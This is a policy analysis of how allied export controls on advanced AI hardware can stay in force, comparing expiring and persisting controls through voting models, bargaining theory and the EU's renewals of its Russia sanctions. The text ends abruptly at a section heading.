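# How to make allied export controls on advanced AI hardware last

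## What are allied export controls on AI hardware, and who keeps them in force?

An export control is a law that requires a firm to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the hardware behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to keep that hardware out of China. The Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 with licence requirements for the machines that make chips. "Allied export controls on AI hardware" loosely refers to these national rules as a group, which are not set out in a treaty or administered by a common body.

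States coordinate export controls for two reasons, as Casey (2023) explained to the US Congress in *Export Controls—International Coordination*. They want to stop a buyer refused by one country from getting the same product in another, and to keep their own exporters from losing sales to foreign rivals. Soon after the United States issued its October 2022 rules, a US official told Reuters that the rules would lose effect over time unless other countries joined, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The controls therefore have to stay in force in several countries, each with its own elections, laws and industrial interests.

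### What the controls cover

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, are processors that do very large numbers of calculations in parallel, which AI models need for training and use. US rules identify them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. A chip above a set TPP threshold needs a licence.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Without it, an AI chip is idle much of the time. The United States began to control exports of this memory separately in December 2024.

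Chipmaking tools are the machines that deposit, etch and print the layers of a chip on a silicon wafer. The lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern with light, are the hardest to replace. The most advanced use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. An older generation uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and can make fairly advanced chips with more effort. Limits on chip exports restrict the computing power that China can buy. Limiting tools as well restricts how far its own factories can replace those imports.

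Since November 2026, US rules have also covered a way around controls on chip exports, in which a data centre in a third country rents computing power to a Chinese company without any chips entering China. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a licence requirement aimed at such arrangements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces controls on dual-use goods.

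### How licensing works

An exporter first checks the control list, which sets out the items that need a licence before export. In the United States this is the Commerce Control List, which gives each item a code; advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. The exporter then checks the destination. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced AI chips needed a licence for export to about 40 countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or a similarly restricted state, wherever that company operated. The November rule extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS regards as places from which chips leak to China, but exempted most sales there to US-headquartered firms.

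BIS also restricts exports based on the customer and the intended use. Exporters need a licence to sell organisations on its Entity List, such as Huawei, items that other buyers can get without one. An ordinary component may also need a licence if the exporter knows it will be used in a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. US citizens and companies need permission even to provide labour or advice to such a factory.

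Most countries' export controls cover only goods that leave their own territory. US law goes further through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US licensing to goods that foreign firms make with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this reach over chipmaking tools. CSIS reads the rule as now covering any foreign tool that contains a US-origin chip, with "US-origin" defined so broadly that it includes effectively every chip in the world. This gives Washington a legal claim over much Dutch and Japanese machinery, but it does not put US inspectors in Dutch or Japanese factories.

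Under a licence requirement, an official approves or refuses the export, so the effect depends on the policy the official follows. A "presumption of denial" means the answer is no unless the applicant shows an unusual reason, while "case-by-case review" gives the application a real chance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. To qualify, the exporter must show that US customers will not wait longer for their own orders, must keep shipments to China and Macau within half of what it ships of that product to US users, and must have an independent US laboratory test the chips before they leave. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so a reseller in a third country still faces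 presumed denial when sending the same chip on to China.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that firms do not apply when they expect a refusal. The chips stayed on the control list throughout, so anyone who checked only whether the United States still controlled the H200 would have missed the change.

### The supplier states

A supplier state is one whose firms make a part of the AI hardware chain that others cannot easily replace. Five matter most.

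The United States is home to Nvidia and AMD, which design the leading AI chips, and to chip toolmakers such as Applied Materials. It also has by far the most developed export control law, and it has led the allies in controlling AI hardware since 2022.

The Netherlands matters because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling them to China since 2019 and extended the restrictions to its best DUV machines in 2023, as Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* recounts. China still supplied 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, which gives the German government an interest in Dutch policy.

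Japan's toolmakers include Tokyo Electron, which earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. In 2023 the Japanese government announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, describes the decision as controversial in Tokyo, where some politicians and executives feared Chinese retaliation.

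The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so a US limit on that product depends heavily on what they ship.

Taiwan matters because its foundry TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes the chips that Nvidia and AMD design. This is why the United States wrote duties for foundries into its own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and its later amendments require a foundry to presume that an advanced processor ordered from it is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the designer or the packaging firm has the right approval or the chip meets set criteria. The presumption makes it harder for a Chinese designer to place an order through a front company.

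Any of the five could open a serious gap by leaving. Without Dutch cooperation, Chinese factories could buy the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and without Taiwanese cooperation, Chinese designers could have those chips made in Taiwan without owning the machines.

### Agreement, list and law

Governments can cooperate on export controls at three levels, and much confusion about "allied controls" comes from conflating them. In a political agreement, governments promise one another to restrict something. A shared control list turns that promise into technical descriptions that every participant uses. The third level is national law, which alone binds exporters. A customs officer in Rotterdam, for example, can stop a machine only because a Dutch regulation requires a licence for it.

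Either the understanding between Washington and The Hague or the Dutch regulation could end without the other. If the understanding collapsed, ASML would still need Dutch licences until a Dutch minister changed the regulation. If the minister repealed the regulation first, Dutch customs could not stop shipments on the basis of the understanding alone, and Washington would have to fall back on its own claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made goods.

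Chip controls today have a firm basis only in national law. US rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, as Casey notes, has no expiry date, unlike earlier statutes. The Dutch regulation of June 2023 relies on a clause of EU law that lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security, and the Japanese measure relies on a 1949 foreign trade act. Taiwan has some limits on advanced chips for China. Allied governments mostly lack equivalents of the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule, so they have fewer tools than the US even where they restrict the same machines.

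The political agreement behind the controls is limited. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached an understanding on chipmaking tools in early 2023 but have never published its terms. South Korea and Taiwan were not part of the reported deal. Controls of this kind are called plurilateral, meaning that a group of willing states adopts them in parallel, outside a regime open to all.

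US export controls introduced since 2022 cover products that the established international lists leave out, so there is no shared list for them. Some like-minded states have tried to harmonise their controls on these products informally, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one" after the regime they work around. Their controls stay aligned only if each government writes the same technical values into its own law and keeps them there.

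Some members of the US Congress want to fill the gap with US law. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would give allies a set period to adopt US limits on chipmaking tools, after which the administration would impose them directly on foreign firms. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026. It quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, as saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in allied quarrels, but it was relaying a Politico report and quoted Sefcovic by name.

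### The bodies that have tried this before

Governments have run joint restrictions through standing bodies for more than seventy years. Most of the evidence on what makes such restrictions last comes from four of these bodies, which differ mainly in how many states it takes to block a decision. A single objecting state can block a decision that requires unanimity, or consensus, but not one that requires a qualified majority, meaning a set share of states or population.

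- COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, ran from 1949 to 1994. Most NATO members, with Japan and later Australia, used it to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. It was informal, worked largely in secret and decided by unanimity.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996 and keeps control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods. It decides by consensus, compliance is voluntary, and its founding document rules out targeting any particular state. Russia is a member, which has all but frozen the list on contested technology.
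- The Council of the EU brings together ministers of the 27 member states. It adopts sanctions and other foreign-policy decisions by unanimity. On trade and most other matters it uses a qualified majority of 55% of the states with 65% of the population.
- The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

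None of these bodies governs the chip controls, but each has faced the same problem of how a group of states keeps a restriction in place after the circumstances that produced it have passed.

### What counts as lasting

"Durable" can mean several things, and a control may be durable in one sense while it fails in another. Three tests separate them.

The easiest test to check is whether a control stays legally in force, since laws are public, but the text alone can mislead. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of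 Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) explains that the two governments had extended the truce to the same date. The rule is still on the books but restricts nobody, so it does not count as in force here.

One test of whether an allied export control has lasted is whether all supplier states still apply it, in their licensing and enforcement as well as in law. A government that keeps its licence requirement but approves nearly every application has in effect left the arrangement. This test is the hardest to check from outside, because governments seldom publish individual licence decisions.

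For a control to last, its technical limits must keep covering the hardware they were meant to cover, even as chips improve and designers work around fixed numbers. After October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that the rules did not cover, and BIS later judged that these gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model on such chips, the H800, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. The October 2022 rules were in force that whole year, but within months they no longer met this condition.

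The tests can conflict. A limit that officials revise every year is more likely to keep pace with the hardware, but each revision also gives allies a chance to drop out.

### Chip controls since October 2022

- 7 October 2022: the United States requires licences for advanced AI chips and related chipmaking tools bound for China.
- Early 2023: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reach an unpublished understanding on chipmaking tools.
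- 2023: Japan announces licence requirements for 23 types of tool; the Netherlands issues its own regulation in June.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brings more chips and tools under licence.
- 2 December 2024: the United States adds high-bandwidth memory, lists 140 more companies and extends its rules on foreign-made tools.
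- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips, and the due-diligence rule for foundries.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to majority-owned affiliates, then suspends the change in November.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces H200 sales to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra records.
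- 15 January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips to case-by-case review.
- 2 April 2026: members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act.
- May 2026: BIS issues guidance on chips bound for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.
- 19 November 2026: the remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) details.
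- Early December 2026: congressional leaders agree to put the MATCH Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*; none is yet law.

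## What changes when a control expires by default instead of persisting?

The US chip rules of October 2022 have no end date, so exporters will need licences until BIS rewrites or withdraws the rules. BIS's suspension of the rule on majority-owned affiliates does have an end date, and the rule will bind exporters again after that date unless BIS acts. The default outcome, meaning what happens if nobody acts, can favour a control or work against it.

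An expiring control ends on a set date unless the parties renew it, while a persisting control stays in force until they remove it. Both can start with the same chips, destinations and licensing policy, but the default determines whether supporters must later collect votes to keep the control or opponents must collect votes to end it.

A government that wants to keep an expiring control must put renewal on the agenda and win enough support before the control's end date. If it succeeds, the control runs for another term. If it fails, or the meeting runs out of time, the control ends and exporters can ship without a licence. A persisting control stays in force, and exporters still need licences, unless a government that wants to end it proposes removal and wins enough support.

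Votes often fail for reasons that have little to do with the control. A new coalition may not have agreed on a position, or a minister may be using the vote in a quarrel about something else. These failures end a control that expires by default, while one that persists stays in force.

### Who can end a control and who can save it

The voting rule determines how easily a vote fails. One objecting state can block a decision under unanimity, but it needs others to join it under a majority rule. Combining the two defaults with the two voting rules gives four cases.

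| Default and voting rule | Who can end the control | Who can save it | Who can demand a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring, unanimity | Any one state, by refusing to renew | Only all the states together | Every state, at each renewal |
| Expiring, majority | A minority large enough to block renewal | A majority | States whose votes complete the majority, at each renewal |
| Persisting, unanimity | Only all the states together | Any one state, by refusing removal | Every state, when others want to remove or amend the control |
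| Persisting, majority | A majority | A minority large enough to block removal | States whose votes complete a majority for removal or amendment |

The last column concerns hold-up, which means using a needed vote to extract a concession on another matter. Suppose ten states would each lose 10 units if a control lapsed, and an eleventh would lose 1. If renewal requires unanimity, the eleventh state can threaten to object. If it did object, it would lose 1 and the others would lose 100 in total, so they have reason to offer it a large concession, perhaps a softer line in an unrelated budget dispute. The threat can work even if the eleventh state supports the control, as long as the others believe it cares less than they do. It can repeat the demand at each renewal vote.

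A majority rule weakens hold-up because a control's supporters can turn to another state if one asks too much for its vote. Unanimity also allows hold-up over a control that persists, but mainly at adoption, when every state must sign. After that, a state that wants a favour has to wait until the others need its vote for something.

Controls that persist until every member agrees to lift them have a different weakness, the reverse veto, which lets one state keep a control in force even if every other state wants it gone. The United States and Britain had that power over the UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s. The reverse veto appeals to governments that worry about allies losing their resolve, but it also lets a state prolong a control because it has misjudged the threat or for commercial reasons. Where amendments also need unanimity, a single state can keep an outdated threshold in place.

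### What repeated renewal does to the odds

Renewal becomes less likely as more states have to agree to it. Let q be the probability that each state backs renewal. If n states decide independently and all must agree, they renew the control with probability qⁿ. The control survives k renewals in a row with probability q^(nk). The table shows these probabilities for a group the size of the EU and for the five supplier states.

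| States and reliability of each | One renewal | Two renewals | Four renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 states, q = 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 27 states, q = 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 5 states, q = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 5 states, q = 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A group of 27 allies that each back renewal 99 times in 100 would lose the control within four renewals about two times in three. For the control to have a 90% chance of surviving four renewals, each of the 27 would have to back renewal about 99.9% of the time. In a group of five, 99.5% would be enough.

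The length of the term also matters, because k is the number of renewal decisions, not years. Five states at q = 0.99 that renew every six months face six votes in three years, and the control survives all six about 74% of the time. With a single three-year term, they face one vote, and the control survives 95% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the long term, because more can change in three years than in six months, so each state's q would probably be lower.

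Under a qualified majority, no single state has much effect on the odds of renewal. Suppose renewal needs 15 of 27 states, as under the EU's 55% rule (ignoring its population test). If each state independently backs renewal 80% of the time, the vote succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Under unanimity, the same states would renew about once in 400 attempts.

When a control persists by default under a unanimity rule, every state must instead agree to remove it. If each of 27 states wants removal with probability 0.01, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 10⁵⁴. Even if each state favours removal with probability 0.9, the group removes the control only 6% of the time. The control is much less protected in a small group. Five states that each favour removal with probability 0.9 would agree on it 59% of the time.

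### How far to trust these numbers

Governments make correlated decisions because they talk to one another beforehand and respond to the same events, such as a war or a truce between Washington and Beijing. If 27 states always made the same decision, they would act as one state, and with q = 0.99 the control would survive four renewals 96% of the time, compared with 34% if they decided independently. The odds for real groups probably fall between those figures, depending on how strongly peer pressure affects a wavering member.

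q also varies by state and year, and one reluctant government can largely determine whether a control survives. If 26 states are certain to renew and the last has a 0.7 probability of renewing each time, the control survives four renewals only 24% of the time. Elections can lower q abruptly, and mounting losses for exporters can lower it slowly. Habit may raise it, since a government that has voted for a control five times finds a sixth vote easy to explain.

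The largest omission from this model is bargaining. A state that objects often wants something, and the others can usually offer it a concession or weaken the text until it agrees. So 1 − qⁿ is better read as the chance that at least one state objects at a given renewal, rather than the chance that the control ends. That chance is 24% for 27 states and 5% for five. The EU's renewals of its sanctions on Russia are the best evidence of how often such objections end a control and how often they are settled with a concession.

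### Where each state issues its own licences

In all four cases in the table, a common decision binds the group. The chip controls rest on national laws instead, so any supplier state could leave on its own, even if the allies wrote a shared control list that they could change only unanimously.

Full coverage therefore requires all five governments to stay in every period. Its probability of surviving is q^(nk), about the same as for an expiring control under unanimity. If each of the five states has a 0.99 chance of staying in each period, full coverage has about a 0.82 chance of lasting four periods. The reverse veto disappears because no state has a vote on another's licences.

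One defection does less damage under national controls, however, because the other states keep theirs, whereas blocking a unanimous renewal ends the control for everyone. Over four periods at q = 0.99, there is about a 17% chance that exactly one of the five states has dropped its control and only about a 1% chance that more have. Whether the remaining four controls are enough depends on which state has left. Without the Netherlands, they would be far less than four-fifths as effective as the original five.

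The default still matters inside each country. To end a regulation that persists, a government must draft a repeal, publish it and explain it to Washington. If the regulation expires, the government can leave by doing nothing. Persistence at home may therefore raise q, each state's reliability per period. If q rose from 0.99 to 0.998, the chance of full coverage over four periods would rise from 82% to 96%. These values are illustrative, and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

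When a control persists by default, inertia keeps it in law but does little to keep licensing strict. BIS, for example, moved the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review without taking it off the control list. A government can quietly relax a persisting control through licensing, without a vote on removing it.

### What models of persisting agreements find

Economists have studied both defaults in domestic budgets. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that divide a fixed budget between a public good and private transfers in each of infinitely many periods. Discretionary spending on the public good lapses unless the parties agree to it again, while mandatory spending, like that on the US health programme Medicare, stays at its last level until they change it.

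Mandatory rules led to higher spending on the public good. Judged at the outset, they also left both parties better off when the parties were patient, power changed hands often and polarization was low. The intuition is that a party that expects to lose office can protect a programme by making it the default its successor inherits.

If the model is applied to export controls, the shared restriction is the public good and each country's export sales are the private transfers. Frequent changes of government are then a reason to let controls persist rather than to set short terms. The other conditions for persistence are harder to meet, because Washington appears to value the chip controls more than The Hague or Tokyo does, and governments close to an election are seldom patient. The model also differs from export controls in a basic way, because it does not let a party withdraw its share of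 the public good, as a supplier state can.

When the parties' preferences change over time, letting each agreement persist by default can cause gridlock. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) models bargaining between players with different interests and changing preferences, where each agreement becomes the default for the next round. In the model, players disagree more often than they would if their decisions didn't affect the default. They also respond less to changed circumstances, and under some conditions they never reach an agreement. This gridlock can arise even between players with very similar preferences, if they are patient enough.

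Suppose two allies both consider a chip threshold too strict this year, and each would gain 1 from loosening it. The more cautious ally sees a 30% chance that conditions will change and it will want the strict threshold back next year, but its partner will refuse. It would then lose 4. The expected loss of 1.2 exceeds the gain of 1, so it votes against a change that both allies currently want. If this year's threshold expired anyway and next year's talks started from a fixed point, loosening it now would not change where those talks start, and the cautious ally would agree.

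Patience has opposite effects in the two models. In Bowen and colleagues' model, it helps make persistence worthwhile, because a patient party values the protection that a default gives it later. In Dziuda and Loeper's, it makes players guard the default so closely that they stop adjusting it. This gridlock is the more worrying result for technical thresholds, which need frequent adjustment. It matters less for the basic rule that advanced chips need a licence, which has less reason to change from year to year.

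Later work on budgets supports mixing discretionary and mandatory rules. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, by Bowen, Chen and colleagues, models parties that value a public good differently and whose values may shift. In the model, discretionary rules alone lead to inefficiency over time. Mandatory rules alone can do the same, and can also waste resources within a single period. Combining the two removes both problems, as does a mandatory programme whose terms vary with circumstances. The version issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research also lists sunset provisions, which end a programme on a set date, among the devices that can supply this flexibility.

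These results concern parties sharing a budget, with no foreign customers and no rival trying to evade the rules. They are evidence about how defaults shape bargaining, but they don't support an estimate of how long an export control would last.

### Why a longer commitment is harder to agree

Budget negotiators cannot choose whom they bargain with, whereas governments must first decide to join a control. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then have to keep it in a repeated prisoners' dilemma. In this game, each side gains briefly by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply.

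Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is easier when states care about the future, because a state that cheats then has more to lose. In Fearon's model, longer horizons and quicker detection of cheating both make more deals enforceable, but longer horizons also make the bargaining stage harder.

His bargaining stage has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. Each holds out, at a cost, until one gives in. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

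(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the gap between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the costs per year that each state bears without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. Fearon gives an example with a gap of 1, costs of 5 for each state and a discount rate of 10%. The expected delay is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. By the same formula, a discount rate of 5% doubles the expected delay to two years and a rate of 2% stretches it to five.

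When states expect to live with a deal for decades, even a small advantage is worth a long fight, because they benefit from it for as long as the deal lasts. Conceding tomorrow is also hardly worse than conceding today. When cooperation has a known end, states settle sooner the less time they have to enjoy the benefits. This is the main theoretical reason to think that an expiry date helps governments to join.

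Fearon's evidence for this part is only suggestive and consists of broad comparisons. Governments quickly agree to intervene together in currency markets for a limited purpose, while disputes over territory, where both sides expect a settlement to last, can go on for decades, as the Russian-Japanese dispute over the Kuril Islands has. These cases differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to duration alone.

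The model also allows only two deals, so the states cannot compromise. Fearon notes that when states can make any offer and know each other's interests, they typically agree at once in such models, but that when they are unsure of each other's interests, the theory gives no clear answer. Some versions still allow long hold-outs.

In groups larger than two, a state that holds out risks the others going ahead without it, which encourages it to settle unless they need its participation. Supplier states are by definition hard to do without. The other allies could not credibly threaten to control lithography machines without the Netherlands, so the threat of exclusion gives them little leverage over it. The MATCH Act looks like an attempt to create leverage another way. Its threat to impose US limits directly on foreign firms would raise the cost of having no agreement, c in Fearon's formula.

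That cost also affects who gets the better terms. In a version of the model where each state knows only its own cost, the state that loses less without an agreement holds out longer and is more likely to get the terms it wants. A supplier country that sees little danger in Chinese AI, and whose firms keep selling during the talks, therefore has a strong bargaining position. A state with a bad deal is also more tempted to break it. ASML and Tokyo Electron both earn a large share of their revenue in China, so an agreement that shared the burden of lost sales would be easier to keep than one that ignored it.

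In Fearon's account of the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In his account of the Uruguay Round, over two decades later, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. These were deadlines for reaching a deal, but a renewal date puts governments under similar pressure. They will tend to save their demands for the last weeks, and if they expect a short extension, the date will not force a decision.

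### Why most treaties have an end date

Governments seem to share the preference for limited terms. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of international agreements and found that the typical one has a finite duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements did, as did over 80% of the economic ones. As she points out, this fits poorly with the conventional view that states make their promises credible by binding themselves.

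Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains finite terms as a form of insurance. Events after signature can change what an agreement is worth, and a government that foresees this may refuse to sign. A finite term limits the damage. Her model predicts that states will use finite terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. Koremenos tested these predictions on a random sample of agreements and found strong support for them.

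*Loosening the ties that bind* (2001) models states that do not know at the start how an agreement will divide the gains but learn from experience. The less they know, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise, meaning variation in outcomes that has nothing to do with the agreement, makes renegotiation less attractive.

Chip controls fit this description closely. In 2022 no supplier state could know how much revenue its firms would lose or how fast China would replace the missing products. The US rules have no end date, though insurance theory would predict one. This is probably because a government that can withdraw its own regulation at any time already has its insurance. An end date would give the member little extra protection and would remove the inertia that keeps members in the group.

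If the allies tried to make leaving harder, they would meet a different obstacle. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts provisions that make exit harder. South Korea might reason this way about high-bandwidth memory. If its government expects the world to depend more on Korean memory in five years, it has grounds to refuse a binding commitment now and ask for better terms later.

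An expiry date makes joining easier and staying less certain, so which design is more likely to produce full coverage depends on the size of each effect. In the earlier illustrative figures, five states keep full coverage over four periods with probability 0.82 under expiring national rules and 0.96 under persisting ones. The persisting design gives better odds of full coverage at the end only if the states are at least 85% as likely to adopt it as the expiring one. If they would adopt an expiring control with probability 0.8 and a persisting one with probability 0.6, the chance of full coverage at the end is about 65% for the expiring control and 58% for the persisting one.

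*Contracting on Time* (2005), a paper on contract theory, describes how two trading partners can each invest efficiently under either fixed-term contracts that they constantly renegotiate or an "evergreen" contract. An evergreen contract has no end date but lets either side leave after giving notice. An export control on these terms would give the remaining allies time to respond before one ally's exit opened a gap. The analogy is imperfect because Chinese buyers would also learn when to have their orders ready.

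### The case for expiry

A control on chips or tools takes sales from particular firms and gives officials the power to decide who may buy what. The people affected can fairly ask their current government to defend it. Ministers have to give reasons and ask for votes to renew a control that expires, whereas a government can enforce a persisting one for years without having chosen it, and without anyone rechecking the reasons for it. Earlier US export control statutes had expiry dates, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not, so members of Congress lost a regular occasion to vote on the whole system.

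An expiry date puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict trade, because the control lapses if they fail to meet it. Supporters of persisting controls may answer that a review clause, which requires officials to re-examine the control by a set date, serves the same purpose without the risk of a lapse. But if ignoring a review has no consequences, officials will often ignore it or produce a document that confirms what they already do.

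Letting a control expire can also produce evidence that keeping it would not. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, points out that when institutions defer to the status quo, a society may never learn the merits of the alternatives. He studies a remedy called adaptive diversification, which broadly means trying more than one policy at once and shifting towards whichever does better. While every supplier state applies the same limits, nobody can observe what Chinese firms would have bought without them, or whether the limits pushed those firms to invest in substitutes. But learning from a lapse could do lasting harm, because no government can recall chips that its firms have already sold.

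A control that persists also grows wider without anyone deciding to widen it, because a fixed technical threshold covers more ordinary products as chips improve. Exporters then spend time on licences for goods that no longer raise concern, and officials have less time for the goods that do. The parties could raise the threshold, but Dziuda and Loeper's result suggests that they may fail to do so even when they broadly agree. When a control expires, its items come off the list, and the parties have to argue for each one again to restore it.

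An end date also lets allies make a believable promise of relief to the target government. If a single ally hostile to the target can instead keep the control in force forever, the others cannot promise relief, and the target has no reason to change its conduct.

These arguments are strongest when a control lapses because its supporters could not make the case for it. Under unanimity, it may lapse because one state wanted a concession on an unrelated issue such as fisheries, in which case the lapse is not evidence about the control's merits. Majority renewal would keep the burden of proof on the supporters and stop a single state from ending the control, but the supplier states have no body that can bind a member by majority vote. For chip controls, expiry would in practice mean an end date in each country's own regulation. If all five dates fell together, each government could make its renewal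 conditional on the others', and one refusal would give the rest an excuse not to renew. Staggering the dates across different years would let each government decide while the other four controls were still in force.

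## What has unanimous renewal done to the EU's sanctions on Russia?

The EU has had sanctions on Russia since March 2014. The main ones expire on a set date unless every member state agrees to renew them, so they are a long test of how expiring controls fare when allies must renew them unanimously. They are also relevant to AI chips because they include a ban on exports of dual-use technology. They have never lapsed, but objections have become common, and since early 2025 the other governments have often had to make concessions to settle them.

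### Two sets of sanctions, each with its own end date

The economic sanctions restrict whole sectors. They cover trade, finance, energy and dual-use technology, and ban imports of seaborne Russian crude oil, according to *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Council adopted the first of them on 31 July 2014. It widened them sharply from February 2022, when it also cut off many ordinary semiconductors that fall below the usual dual-use thresholds.

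The individual listings target named people and firms. A listed person cannot enter the EU, banks there must freeze their assets, and nobody in the EU may give them money. The Council listed the first 21 people on 17 March 2014. By September 2026 the list, which included Vladimir Putin, had more than 3,000 names, as Interfax-Ukraine's *EU Council extends sanctions over violations of Ukraine's territorial integrity* (2026) reports.

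Both regimes rest on Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, under which the Council takes foreign-policy decisions, normally by unanimity. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2648* (2025) did little more than replace one sentence so that the economic sanctions would apply until 31 July 2026. The reason given in its preamble is that Russia continues to violate the ban on the use of force, and that the EU should keep all its measures in place while it does. This reasoning supports sanctions that last as long as the violation, but the clause with legal effect contains only an end date.

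Exporters and customs officers follow separate EU regulations that turn these decisions into directly binding law. The regulations have no end date, and the Council can adopt them by qualified majority. But they require a valid decision, so a single state can remove the legal basis for the whole measure by refusing to renew the decision.

### The count and the odds

The dates in the Council's decisions give the number of renewals.

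| | Economic sanctions | Individual listings |
|---|---|---|
| First adopted | 31 July 2014 | 17 March 2014 |
| First end date | 31 July 2015 | 17 September 2014 |
| Six-month renewals | 22 | 24 |
| Other renewals | one of 12 months | one of seven days, one of 36 months |
| Current end date | 31 July 2027 | 22 September 2029 |
| Lapses | none | none |

That makes 49 renewals, or 48 without the seven-day extension, which only bought time for the talks that followed.

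If 27 states decided independently and each backed renewal 99 times in 100, the economic sanctions would have survived 23 renewals about once in 500 tries. Both regimes would have survived their combined 48 renewals about once in 450,000. For an even chance of surviving all 48, each state would have had to back renewal about 99.95% of the time.

Eight rounds of renewal took place between January 2025 and September 2026, and at least five drew an objection that took until the last days to settle. If each state independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to each renewal, only about two rounds would have drawn an objection on average. States therefore objected more often than that, and the sanctions survived because the other states settled every objection.

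Earlier renewals were easier, partly because EU leaders agreed in March 2015 to tie the economic sanctions to the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire terms for eastern Ukraine. As long as Russia had not carried them out, governments had a shared reason to renew. Even so, Italy delayed the December 2015 renewal for some days because it wanted a proper discussion first.

Five settled disputes are weak evidence about how the next one will end. Even if each had carried a 45% risk of a lapse, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance of all five ending without one. The full run of 48 renewals without a lapse is stronger evidence, since it would have been about as unlikely with a risk of only 6% each time. But a control that faced a 6% risk at every six-monthly vote would still have only a 54% chance of lasting five years. The EU's record is compatible with a fairly fragile arrangement that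 has been lucky.

### What the objecting states received

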